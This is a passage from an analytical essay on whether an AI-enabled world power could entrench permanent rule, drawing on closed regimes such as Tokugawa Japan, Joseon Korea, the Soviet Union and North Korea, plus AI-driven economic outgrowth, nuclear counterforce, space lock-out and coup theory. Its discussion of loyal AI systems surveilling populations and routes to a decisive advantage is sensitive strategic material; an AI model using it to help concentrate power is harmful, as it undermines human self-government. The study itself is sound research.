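In the same decade the shogunate banned Japanese from travelling abroad and set the death penalty for anyone who left and came back. It expelled the Portuguese, whom it associated with Christianity, and confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Families had to register with Buddhist temples to prove they weren't Christian, and inspectors checked imported books.

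Historians once called this policy national seclusion. Ronald Toby, in *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* (1984), argued that the term is misleading because the shogunate conducted active diplomacy with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands and used it to impress people at home. The shogunate also received regular reports on world affairs from the Dutch, who warned it in 1852 that an American fleet was coming, but it lacked the money and authority to act on this information.

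The Tokugawa shogunate had no general right to tax the domains, and it paid for national government largely out of its own lands, which produced about 15 percent of the country's assessed harvest. When revenue fell short, it debased the coinage. In 1843 it tried to take over other lords' lands around Edo and Osaka, but met furious resistance and gave up within months. Over the same years, the big outer domains of Chōshū and Satsuma put their finances in order.

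Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate's chief minister asked all the lords for advice, including the outer ones, which was unusual. This showed them that the government was unsure of itself and gave them a voice in national policy. In 1858 the shogunate signed a trade treaty without the approval of the emperor, who had great prestige but almost no power. Its opponents could now rally around him as a rival authority. In 1860 samurai assassinated the minister responsible for the treaty. Two years later the shogunate relaxed the residence rule, hoping to free money for defence, and let the hostages go home.

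The shogunate then collapsed quickly. Chōshū and Satsuma bought Western rifles and ships and formed a secret alliance in 1866. That summer the shogunate sent an army to punish Chōshū and lost to a much smaller force. The last shogun gave up his powers in 1867, and the alliance defeated his troops early the next year.

Japan shows how outsiders can unsettle a stable society. For more than two centuries the outer lords had armies and grievances, but they made no serious attempt to overthrow the shogunate until foreigners had shown that it couldn't defend the country. *AGI and Lock-in* also uses Japan as an example, but focuses on guns, which it describes as almost completely suppressed until Perry's visit pushed the government to take them up again. That account is a little too simple, because the domains had kept matchlocks in their armouries all along.

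Historians disagree about what drove the rebels. In 1940, E. H. Norman described an alliance of lower samurai and merchants against a decaying feudal order. In *Chōshū in the Meiji Restoration* (1961), Albert Craig argued almost the reverse, that Chōshū could act because its old institutions, including the loyalty of its samurai and its reserve funds, still worked. If Craig is right, the shogunate fell because it had left a second working government intact inside its borders.

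### Joseon Korea

Japan's new rulers soon forced Korea to open its ports, as Perry had forced Japan to open its own. Korea's Joseon dynasty lasted 518 years, from 1392 to 1910.

Joseon Korea allowed hardly anyone to leave except on official missions, mostly to China. It restricted Japanese traders to a walled compound at Busan. When a storm wrecked a Dutch ship on the Korean coast in 1653, officials refused to let the crew leave. The ship's bookkeeper, Hendrick Hamel, escaped by boat to Japan thirteen years later. In the nineteenth century the state executed Catholic converts, including thousands in the persecution that began in 1866. Officials won their posts through examinations in the Confucian classics. In principle most free men could take them, but a hereditary elite, the yangban, held most of the higher posts, and the rules discriminated against the sons of concubines.

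In *Politics and Policy in Traditional Korea* (1975), James Palais attributed the dynasty's long life to a balance between the king and this elite. The king needed the yangban to govern, and they needed him to confer office and rank, so neither side had much reason to destroy the other. Palais argued that the same balance made the state incapable of large reforms, because any king who tried to tax the yangban properly was attacking the people who ran his government.

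From 1575 officials split into factions that became hereditary, and losers in their quarrels faced exile or execution. Two strong kings in the eighteenth century kept the factions in check by sharing posts among them. The second died in 1800 and left the throne to a child. For most of the next six decades, the families of royal wives, above all the Andong Kim, controlled appointments and sold offices. Buyers recovered the price from the peasants. Large revolts followed in 1811 and 1862, but the state survived both. In the 1860s a regent, the father of another boy king, made the yangban pay a household tax and closed hundreds of their private academies. Opponents forced him from power in 1873.

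Japanese scholars of the colonial period cited these feuds as proof that Koreans could not govern themselves. Later Korean historians rejected this claim as a justification for conquest and pointed to signs of commercial growth and reform. The dates partly support them, since factions had troubled the court for three centuries without bringing down the dynasty.

Joseon had survived its earlier foreign wars with help from China or by submitting to it. A Ming army helped it when Japan invaded in the 1590s. The Manchus, who later conquered China, defeated Joseon in 1637 but left the king on his throne in return for tribute. In 1876 Japanese gunboats forced Korea to sign a trade treaty. Chinese troops put down a mutiny in Seoul in 1882 and a pro-Japanese coup in 1884. When a peasant rebellion broke out in 1894, the court again asked China for soldiers.

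This time Japan sent a bigger force, seized the royal palace and defeated China in the war that followed. The peace treaty of 1895 ended Korea's tributary relationship with China, whose protection it had relied on for three centuries. The king turned to Russia, and governed for a year from inside the Russian legation, but Japan defeated Russia too in 1905. It then took over Korea's foreign relations, disbanded the Korean army in 1907 and annexed the country in 1910, only fifteen years after Korea had lost China's protection.

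### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union dissolved 74 years after the Bolsheviks seized power in 1917. No foreign army had brought it down, and its nuclear arsenal was still intact.

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to go abroad, and most had no chance of getting one. Censors read everything before publication, and transmitters jammed foreign radio stations. The Communist Party was the only legal party, and its committees kept lists of important posts, from factory director to newspaper editor, that nobody could fill without their approval. Every ambitious person therefore depended on the party, whether or not they believed in it.

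By the 1980s many party members no longer believed in the system. Bryan Caplan, whose argument *AGI and Lock-in* cites, thinks they lost faith because people in non-totalitarian countries were so obviously "richer and happier". Senior officials could see this best because they travelled and read uncensored reports. Closure had kept the news mainly from ordinary citizens, whose faith mattered less to the regime's survival.

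Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in 1985, still believed in socialism and thought that openness would revive it. He relaxed censorship, and newspapers began to print accounts of Stalin's crimes and of current failures. He took power away from the party apparatus, which might have removed him as it had removed Khrushchev in 1964. In 1989 he held contested elections to a new national congress, and when the communist governments of eastern Europe fell later that year, he didn't send troops to save them. In 1990 the party gave up its legal monopoly of power. (Whether a regime's aims can survive a change of ruler is a question for later.)

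The Soviet Union's structure turned a crisis of the regime into the end of the state. The country consisted of fifteen republics, each named after a nationality, with its own borders, legislature, ministries and constitutional right to secede. That right had no practical force while one party ran all fifteen. Once competitive elections reached the republics in 1990, local leaders had to answer to voters, and they already had states to lead. Ronald Suny, in *The Revenge of the Past* (1993), argued that Soviet policy had done much to build the nations that later broke away.

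Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. In June the Russian republic, which contained about half the Soviet population, declared that its laws overrode Soviet ones, and a year later it elected Boris Yeltsin president. In August 1991 a group that included the head of the KGB and the defence minister tried to restore the old order by force. Their coup failed in three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. On 1 December more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters chose independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus announced that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

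Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms in 1992, mainly blamed the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, which left the state unable to pay for imported grain. Stephen Kotkin, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), thought the Soviet system could have kept declining for years without collapsing if Mikhail Gorbachev had not tried to humanise it. Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) also stresses Gorbachev's choices, including economic measures that wrecked the state's finances. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because North Korea's regime survived much worse hardship a few years later and is still in power.

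### North Korea

By September 2026, North Korea had lasted 78 years, longer than the Soviet Union, whose army installed North Korea's first leader, Kim Il Sung. Three generations of the Kim family have ruled the country.

North Korea is the most thoroughly closed of the six. Citizens need permits to travel within the country or leave it. The radios on sale receive only state stations, and almost nobody has access to the internet. The state classifies families by what their ancestors did around the time of its founding, and a bad classification can bar a person from university, the party or the capital. A 2020 law set penalties up to death for distributing South Korean films and music. Border closures during the pandemic made the country harder still to leave, and the number of North Koreans who reached the South fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021. By 2024 it had recovered only to 236.

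Kim Il Sung faced one serious challenge from within the party, in 1956, and purged the people behind it. He also arranged the succession early. His son Kim Jong Il appeared in public as heir in 1980 and had spent years placing his own people in the party and the army by the time his father died in 1994. Kim Jong Un had much less preparation before he took over in 2011. In 2013 he ordered the execution of his uncle, who was probably the second most powerful man in the country, and in 2017 his exiled half-brother died in a nerve-agent attack at Kuala Lumpur airport. South Korea's intelligence service said in 2024 that Kim Jong Un's daughter, then about eleven, was his most likely successor.

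North Korea's regime faced its worst test after Soviet aid stopped in 1991. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, in *Famine in North Korea* (2007), estimate that the famine of the 1990s killed between 600,000 and a million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. The state's food rations failed, and people survived by trading in illegal markets, which later brought in South Korean dramas. The markets were a large gap in enforcement, but they didn't give anyone the means to organise against the government.

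Andrei Lankov, in *The Real North Korea* (2013), argues that the North Korean elite has good reason to avoid reforms like Gorbachev's. South Korea is far richer and speaks the same language, so people in a reformed North might well demand unification, and officials would then lose their positions and perhaps their freedom. If so, the example of richer countries nearby, which helped to demoralise Soviet officials, has made North Korean officials more determined to keep power.

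Outsiders have also rescued North Korea more than once. Chinese troops saved it from defeat in 1950, and China has supplied most of its trade since the Soviet collapse. In 2024 North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia and sent thousands of soldiers to fight against Ukraine, in exchange for money, fuel and military technology. In 2026 it has nuclear weapons and two great powers as allies, which makes invasion very unlikely. It is hard to tell how much of its endurance comes from control at home, because it has never had to survive for long without a patron.

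### Survivors with neighbours

Most of these regimes attract attention because they lasted, so we can't conclude from them that closure makes a state last. The Khmer Rouge sealed off Cambodia about as tightly as anyone has ever sealed a country, but ruled for only four years. A fair test would compare closed states with otherwise similar open ones and include all the failures. The six cases also aren't independent, since Japan opened Korea by copying what America had done to Japan, and the Soviet Union created North Korea.

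80,000 Hours argues that no oppressive regime has lasted in unchanging form for more than a century or so, because of war, resistance and the deaths of dictators. The Tokugawa residence rule lasted 227 years and Venice's hereditary council lasted nearly five centuries, so a limit of about a century seems too low for closed regimes that aren't totalitarian, though even five centuries is far short of a million years.

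Every one of these regimes had neighbours, and outsiders helped to end all five that fell. A world government would have no outside enemies like Thebes or Napoleon, but it would still have some of the same weaknesses. If the number of helots had stayed constant, there would have been 18 for each Spartan citizen at Sparta's peak and more than 120 by 371 BCE, and the ratio would have kept rising even without Thebes. Neighbours also helped some of these regimes survive. China rescued both Joseon and North Korea, and Ober and Weingast think that fear of rival cities and of the helots gave Spartans a reason to keep to their own rules.

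None of the six regimes ever fully met the first criterion, so the table marks that criterion as failed only when outsiders defeated the regime or forced terms on it that it could not undo. The last column gives the weakness most likely to have mattered if there had been no outsiders. Both columns involve judgement, particularly for Sparta, where Xenophon's complaints suggest that the citizens' goals had changed before Leuctra.

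| Regime | Criterion that failed first | What happened | Main weakness apart from outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparta, c. 550–371 BCE | No outside rivals | Thebes won at Leuctra and freed Messenia | Enforcement: too few citizens to hold down the helots |
| Venice, 1297–1797 | No outside rivals | Napoleon declared war, and the council dissolved itself | A shrinking nobility, though no faction had threatened it seriously since 1355 |
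| Tokugawa Japan, 1603–1868 | No outside rivals | American warships forced Japan open, and outer domains then overthrew the shogun | Factions: lords with their own armies |
| Joseon Korea, 1392–1910 | No outside rivals | Japan defeated Korea's Chinese protector and later annexed the country | Factions: court families and an elite that blocked reform |
| Soviet Union, 1917–1991 | Stable goals | The leadership gave up the party's monopoly, and the republics broke away | Factions: republics able to become states |
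| North Korea, 1948– | None so far | Patrons, nuclear weapons and tight control have kept it standing | Stable goals: each succession depends on one family |

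## Could a world power rule out every outside rival?

To avoid losing to an outside rival, as Sparta and Venice did, a world power would first need a lead large enough to beat every existing rival, and to keep that lead long enough to use it. It would then have to control every place where a new rival could grow, for as long as it ruled.

*AGI and Lock-in* concentrates on preventing new rivals. It assumes an institution whose military and economic dominance nobody contests. That dominance would let the institution build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, and it would then need few of its resources to watch anyone who might become dangerous. The argument seems sound if one accepts the starting assumption, but in 2026 no country is close to such dominance, and nine have nuclear weapons.

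### Routes to a decisive lead

A lead is decisive if it lets the leader dominate the world whatever everyone else does. In 2014, Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage. AI could produce one through faster research, faster economic growth or better weapons.

A research lead could grow very quickly once AI was speeding up its own improvement. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill expects that even a small lead could soon become decisive, and that one country or coalition would end up far more powerful than all others. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. But the follower is still only six months behind, so if progress hits a ceiling, the gap soon closes. To stay ahead, the leader has to use those six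 months to get something that the follower can't get by waiting.

One possibility is most of the world's economy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could get there without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and when two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them never changes. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more workers. Davidson's simplest model makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size, so dY/dt = kY², which gives

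Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. The table applies the formula to two economies that don't trade, one starting twice as large as the other.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

With these numbers the larger economy becomes infinite in year 50, which is impossible, but the argument only requires output to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks mature technology could double it in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave only a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress.

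Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single economy, so if the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, tried to grow alone, the countries producing the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (The factor must apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times 25 percent would exceed total world output.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

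No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, American chipmakers would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leading country would recover quickly at the growth rates he assumes, and it could avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

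A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world also sets a precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might prevent this. A single country faces less risk because its government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could do it. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might acquire a trillion dollars' worth of self-replicating machinery. It would have to double that stock every month to overtake the rest of the world's physical capital, worth about $400 trillion, within nine months. Davidson first estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but later came to think faster doubling was more plausible.

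### Imitation

Followers can copy what leaders have to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. Davidson finds this ability to catch up by copying the most convincing objection to his own argument. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also train their models on the output of any AI they can buy access to, and take apart chips and robots.

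In December 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest public American ones. The real gap may be wider, since the leading labs also have stronger models they haven't released. Imitation has evidently kept the followers close so far, but a lead of a few months would matter much more if progress became many times faster.

Even if the United States had a monopoly on advanced AI, production might not stay there. Most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer. In January 2026, its policy instead favoured technology exports.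 The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled ahead of the rest, but it describes these exports as a means to American dominance. They may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but those countries could also copy the technology.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could do this only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led coalition would be most likely to make that effort, by extending today's export controls on AI chips, though a small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thinks secrecy would become much easier once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no human would know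 the secrets. The commenter believes even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo.

### Sabotage and nuclear deterrence

Other countries might well attack a state that tried to get far ahead in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and already has the means to prevent it. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by trying to get far ahead. The paper calls this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

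The comparison is imperfect. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, while a saboteur has to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's project has become too dangerous to leave alone. Rapid progress inside a laboratory might show few outward signs, and the leader could spread its computers over many hidden sites. Sabotage also mostly delays a project, since the victim can replace its chips and start again. The leader can use sabotage too, and if it managed to wreck every follower's project year after year, it would already be preventing rivals from emerging.

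Nuclear weapons are a stronger obstacle, because they let a country that has lost the race refuse to submit. Deterrence works if a country can still retaliate after a surprise attack. To defeat it, an attacker must destroy nearly all of the country's weapons before launch (a counterforce strike) and intercept the rest. If a country has 1,000 warheads, a first strike destroys 99 percent of them, and missile defences stop nine of the remaining ten, the last one can still destroy a city.

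AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by the mid-2030s by making military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leader could then build what it needed for a counterforce strike before weaker countries could build countermeasures. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that this would take two to five years once a country had a sufficient lead in AI. One obstacle is launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack. The attacker might prevent such a launch by using stealthy weapons, or by hacking or disrupting the links that carry the warning. Defenders could expand their arsenals, put them on higher alert or form alliances, but pimpale thinks the side with better AI would adapt faster.

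If followers stay only months behind, they could spend most of those two to five years building the same hardware. Present defences are also far too weak. The United States is planning a missile shield called Golden Dome, but according to a workshop summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2025), it can't protect the country completely. Its main value would be in deterring limited nuclear strikes, the summary says, because an enemy would have to fire a large salvo to get through.

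Deterrence works better against conquest than against economic growth. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an army marching on its capital, but hardly to stop another country's economy from doubling in a year. A dominant power might therefore outgrow a nuclear-armed state without being able to rule it. The world would then have no singleton in Bostrom's sense, though the smaller state's independence would depend on its weapons still deterring an opponent that kept getting richer.

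### Control of departure

A lead on Earth may also be temporary, because the leader's growth slows when it reaches the limits of technology, and other countries catch up. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that had 90 percent of world output and claimed the same share of the solar system's resources could keep 90 percent for good. It is less clear whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim more than 60 percent of those resources.

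The same resources make escape dangerous to a world power. A small group that escaped with self-replicating machines could eventually build an economy larger than the Earth's. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base. Sending a single craft would take a very small fraction of that energy.

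A world power might be unable to catch people who fled to another star. If they travelled at 90 percent of the speed of light, they would reach a star 100 light years away in 111 years. Pursuers travelling at 99 percent would take 101 years, so they could leave up to ten years later and still arrive first. But if the escapers also travelled at 99 percent, no pursuer could gain more than about a year on them over that distance.

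A permanent singleton has to control every departure into space or occupy everything within reach before anyone else does. Occupation works only if distant colonies stay loyal even though messages take years to reach them. If the singleton doubted their loyalty, it could keep everyone at home until it had better means of control, as Bostrom suggested.

For now, everything that goes to space leaves from a launch site on Earth, and SpaceX dominates the launch business. It carried out 168 launches in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and put over 70 percent of all payload into orbit, according to the space blog Behind the Black. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why the company's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 percent of global launch capacity. The US military advantage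 is less secure. Abramson, Blanc and colleagues (2026) warn in *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* that it has been eroding as China invests more.

*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines how a leader might use such dominance. The most obvious weapon, orbital debris, would probably not work. *Could space debris block access to outer space?* explains that a country trying to fill the orbits with debris would have to act in secret and could launch only a limited amount before others stopped it. Its rivals could also shield their rockets without adding too much weight.

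The leader could try to keep rivals out of space without force, by occupying the best orbits with data centres and claiming the best sites on the Moon. Stone and colleagues call this soft lock-out. They estimate that it would add $49–73 billion, or 5 to 7 percent, to the cost of a rival space industry worth about $1 trillion, which no great power would find prohibitive.

Hard lock-out would use armed satellites to destroy rockets as they climbed. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system able to attempt this would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford it, since Golden Dome would have similar capabilities and cost an estimated $1.2 trillion over the same period. *Freedom in outer space at risk*, from the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, warns of the same danger and compares such weapons to the fleets naval powers once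 used to control trade routes.

However, the estimate assumes today's fixed launch sites, and rivals could respond by launching many rockets in quick succession, attacking the satellites or threatening war on Earth. Some already have relevant weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) reports that China is investing in anti-satellite weapons and that Russia is experimenting with a nuclear-armed satellite. Stone and colleagues give about a 5 percent chance that hard lock-out produces a decisive advantage, 85 percent that it produces a large lead from which a well-resourced follower could still recover, and 10 percent that the balance of power in space reflects the one on Earth. In the podcast, Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

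These odds apply to a leader that still has armed rivals on Earth. A power that already ruled the whole planet could close the launch sites and inspect the rocket factories, which should be much easier than shooting down another country's rockets. Launch control looks more useful for keeping a singleton than for creating one. It has to be in place before anyone settles beyond Earth, because a colony with its own industry could launch from low-gravity worlds that nobody on Earth controlled.

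Two critics of space settlement give further reasons to expect rivals from it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlers would diverge from the people of Earth, eventually into separate species, and that the ability to redirect asteroids would give them enormously powerful weapons. He also thinks space technology could help a tyranny rule the Earth, and he would prefer that humanity give up large-scale settlement. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018) that distance would make any common government impossible. Colonies whose people differed in body and values would not know one another's intentions, and each might strike first for fear that the others would.

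Both argue about whether people should settle space, but their reasoning also applies to a ruler who only wants to stay in power. If they are right, such a ruler should allow no independent settlement. The wars Torres describes are harder to predict, because a colony gains by striking first only if attack is easier than defence.

### Defence dominance

If territory is much easier to hold than to take, weak powers can survive next to strong ones. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage for a time, until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests the advantage might become permanent between star systems. An invader would have to carry its forces across light years, while the defender could draw on the resources of a whole star system. At technological maturity, when nearly every important technology exists, attackers would be unlikely to invent new methods.

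Whoever first held each star system could then keep it indefinitely, unless they gave it away or traded it. The original division, whether by first arrival, auction or treaty, would settle who held power for the rest of history, even without a singleton.

Defence dominance would therefore help a singleton that had taken everything before others got there, but it would also prevent the singleton from undoing its first serious mistake. The centre could not retake a colony that broke away, even though the colony could not conquer anyone else. Defence might also lose its advantage, because the most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy could be enormous and easy to hit, and protecting them could take more resources than attacking them.

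A lasting balance could exist on Earth as well. MacAskill describes a treaty that two countries enforce by building loyalty to it into all their police and military AI systems. Each country could check the other's systems. The countries would remain separate powers if the treaty covered only a few matters, but if it settled every important dispute between them, it would start to look like a singleton in the form of a federation.

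### Alien civilisations

*AGI and Lock-in* counts aliens as the main exception to its claim that a dominant institution could prevent all disruption by other intelligent beings. They might already be stronger than the institution at first contact, however completely it controlled the Earth's inhabitants. Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate when a meeting might occur. If advanced life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear long after today, on planets around long-lived stars, which makes humans seem strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that expanding civilisations will fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers, so a species like ours can only appear before that happens.

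The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of unlikely evolutionary steps from the history of life on Earth, and estimate how often expanding civilisations appear by assuming that humanity arrived at a typical time for one. Because nobody has seen such civilisations in the sky, the researchers infer that they expand so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do. On these assumptions, a civilisation descended from ours could meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

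The estimate depends on a single known case of advanced life and assumes that our early arrival needs explaining. If planets around long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, humans may not be early. MacAskill gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if Earth never produced another civilisation.

If Hanson and colleagues are right, an order could last for a hundred million years before it met another civilisation, far beyond the threshold for permanence, but it would have little chance of ruling without rivals for a trillion years. An order that had stayed on Earth for fear of losing control of colonies might then face a neighbour with the resources of millions of galaxies. One that had expanded early would have a better chance of holding its frontier, especially if defence were easier than attack.

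## Could it do without human supporters who might turn on it?

A ruler with no outside rivals left could still lose power to the people who carry out the orders. For individual rulers, these people have been a much bigger danger than foreign armies. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected every case between 1946 and 2008 in which an authoritarian leader lost office by unconstitutional means. The cause is clear for 303 of them:

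| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are members of the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces. The two-thirds figure excludes leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a party vote or a hereditary succession, so it doesn't apply to all dictators. Still, a world without foreign states would have directly prevented only 16 of these 303 falls, though it might also have prevented a few of the coups that foreign governments encouraged.

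A regime can outlast its leader. When extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime survived. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set* covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and finds that only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Svolik's figures therefore overstate the danger to a world order that could replace its leader and keep its aims. But if every change of leader carried a 45 percent risk of ending the order, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of surviving five of them.

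### Why rulers need supporters

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, survey the formal models of dictatorship and stress that no dictator rules alone. The best-known account of how rulers keep their essential supporters is selectorate theory, from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs.

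Suppose the Concord's ruler needs 100 supporters out of a selectorate of 10,000 and pays each $1 million a year. A supporter who helps a challenger into office can't be sure of keeping a place, because the challenger will also need only 100 people. If the challenger picks them at random, the supporter's chance of being included is 1 percent, and expected pay drops to $10,000 a year. The challenger can offer a large reward immediately but can't credibly promise to keep paying it. If the ruler needed half the selectorate, as in a simple democracy, the chance would be 50 percent and supporters would risk much less by switching.

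On this theory, rulers can buy loyalty more cheaply as the winning coalition shrinks relative to the selectorate. Geddes and colleagues agree that rulers depend on a small group, but they think it matters more whose interests the group represents and how far it can restrain the ruler. They also object that the theory treats the sizes of the coalition and the selectorate as fixed, so it can't explain why one kind of regime turns into another. The 205 removals by insiders suggest a further limit. Fear of losing a place may deter a supporter acting alone, but a few plotters who trust one another can agree beforehand how to divide the new posts.

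According to Svolik, rulers and their allies fall out so often because no independent authority can enforce a bargain between them and either side can resort to violence. The allies' only real protection is the threat of a coup. Because a coup is risky, they may tolerate a small power grab, and a ruler who gets away with several can become too strong for them to remove. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats and expects them to be rare. Stalin and Saddam Hussein were both established autocrats; Stalin died of a stroke, and Saddam fell to a foreign invasion. An established autocrat who ruled the world would face no foreign invasion, but could still lose power to a popular uprising, an assassin or old age.

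### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and it seems to force every government to choose between a weak army and a dangerous one. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual reasoning is flawed because officers who overthrow a government must then defeat the state's enemies themselves. If a general's coup has a 60 percent chance of success, and the general would then have an even chance of holding off an invader, the general's chance of ending up securely in power is only 30 percent. A stronger invader would lower that chance and give the general more reason to stay loyal.

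If that is right, a world ruler would lose a useful source of loyalty, since the general's chance goes back up to 60 percent once there is no invader. This extends the argument to a case that no army has ever faced. On the other hand, a state without enemies can make do with a much smaller force. It would still need one able to put down any rebellion on Earth, though, and that force could presumably take the capital.

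Human rulers have found partial remedies, such as setting armed bodies against one another. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* argues that the right remedy depends on whether the ruler can trust commanders' promises. Commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a ruler who shares power with them. Where commanders can't guarantee the discipline of other officers, rulers have little reason to rely on their promises and tend to build a mass party or a paramilitary force as a counterweight.

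Regimes founded in rebellion are unusually durable. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine attribute this to trust between leaders and commanders. To win, rebel leaders have to give their commanders real authority, and after years of fighting together, each side can believe the other's promises. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell (2018) add that such a victory shows potential challengers how strong the new ruler's supporters are. They estimate that leaders who seized power by replacing a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who took power irregularly but left the regime in place.

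The founders of a world government would probably enjoy both advantages, having just defeated everyone else. But Sudduth and Bell find that the protection fades as alliances shift and does little against insiders, who can remove a leader without fighting the leader's whole coalition. The founders' comradeship also would not automatically pass to their successors.

### When a ruling group holds together

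In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruling group whose members cannot make binding promises. Any subgroup with more combined power than the rest can eliminate the others, and the survivors can then do the same to one another. Members want above all to survive, and they look ahead, so nobody joins a purge that would lead to their own removal in the next round.

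A group is therefore stable if no smaller group inside it is both strong enough to take over and stable itself. One person alone is stable by definition, and the larger cases follow step by step. Suppose all members have exactly equal power and a takeover needs a strict majority:

- In a group of two, neither member has a majority, so the pair holds.
- In a group of three, any two can remove the third. They are then a stable pair, so the three split.
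- In a group of four, a takeover needs three members. But three would split again, and whoever expected to be the next victim would refuse to join, so the four hold.
- Groups of five, six and seven all contain a majority of four, which is stable, so they split.
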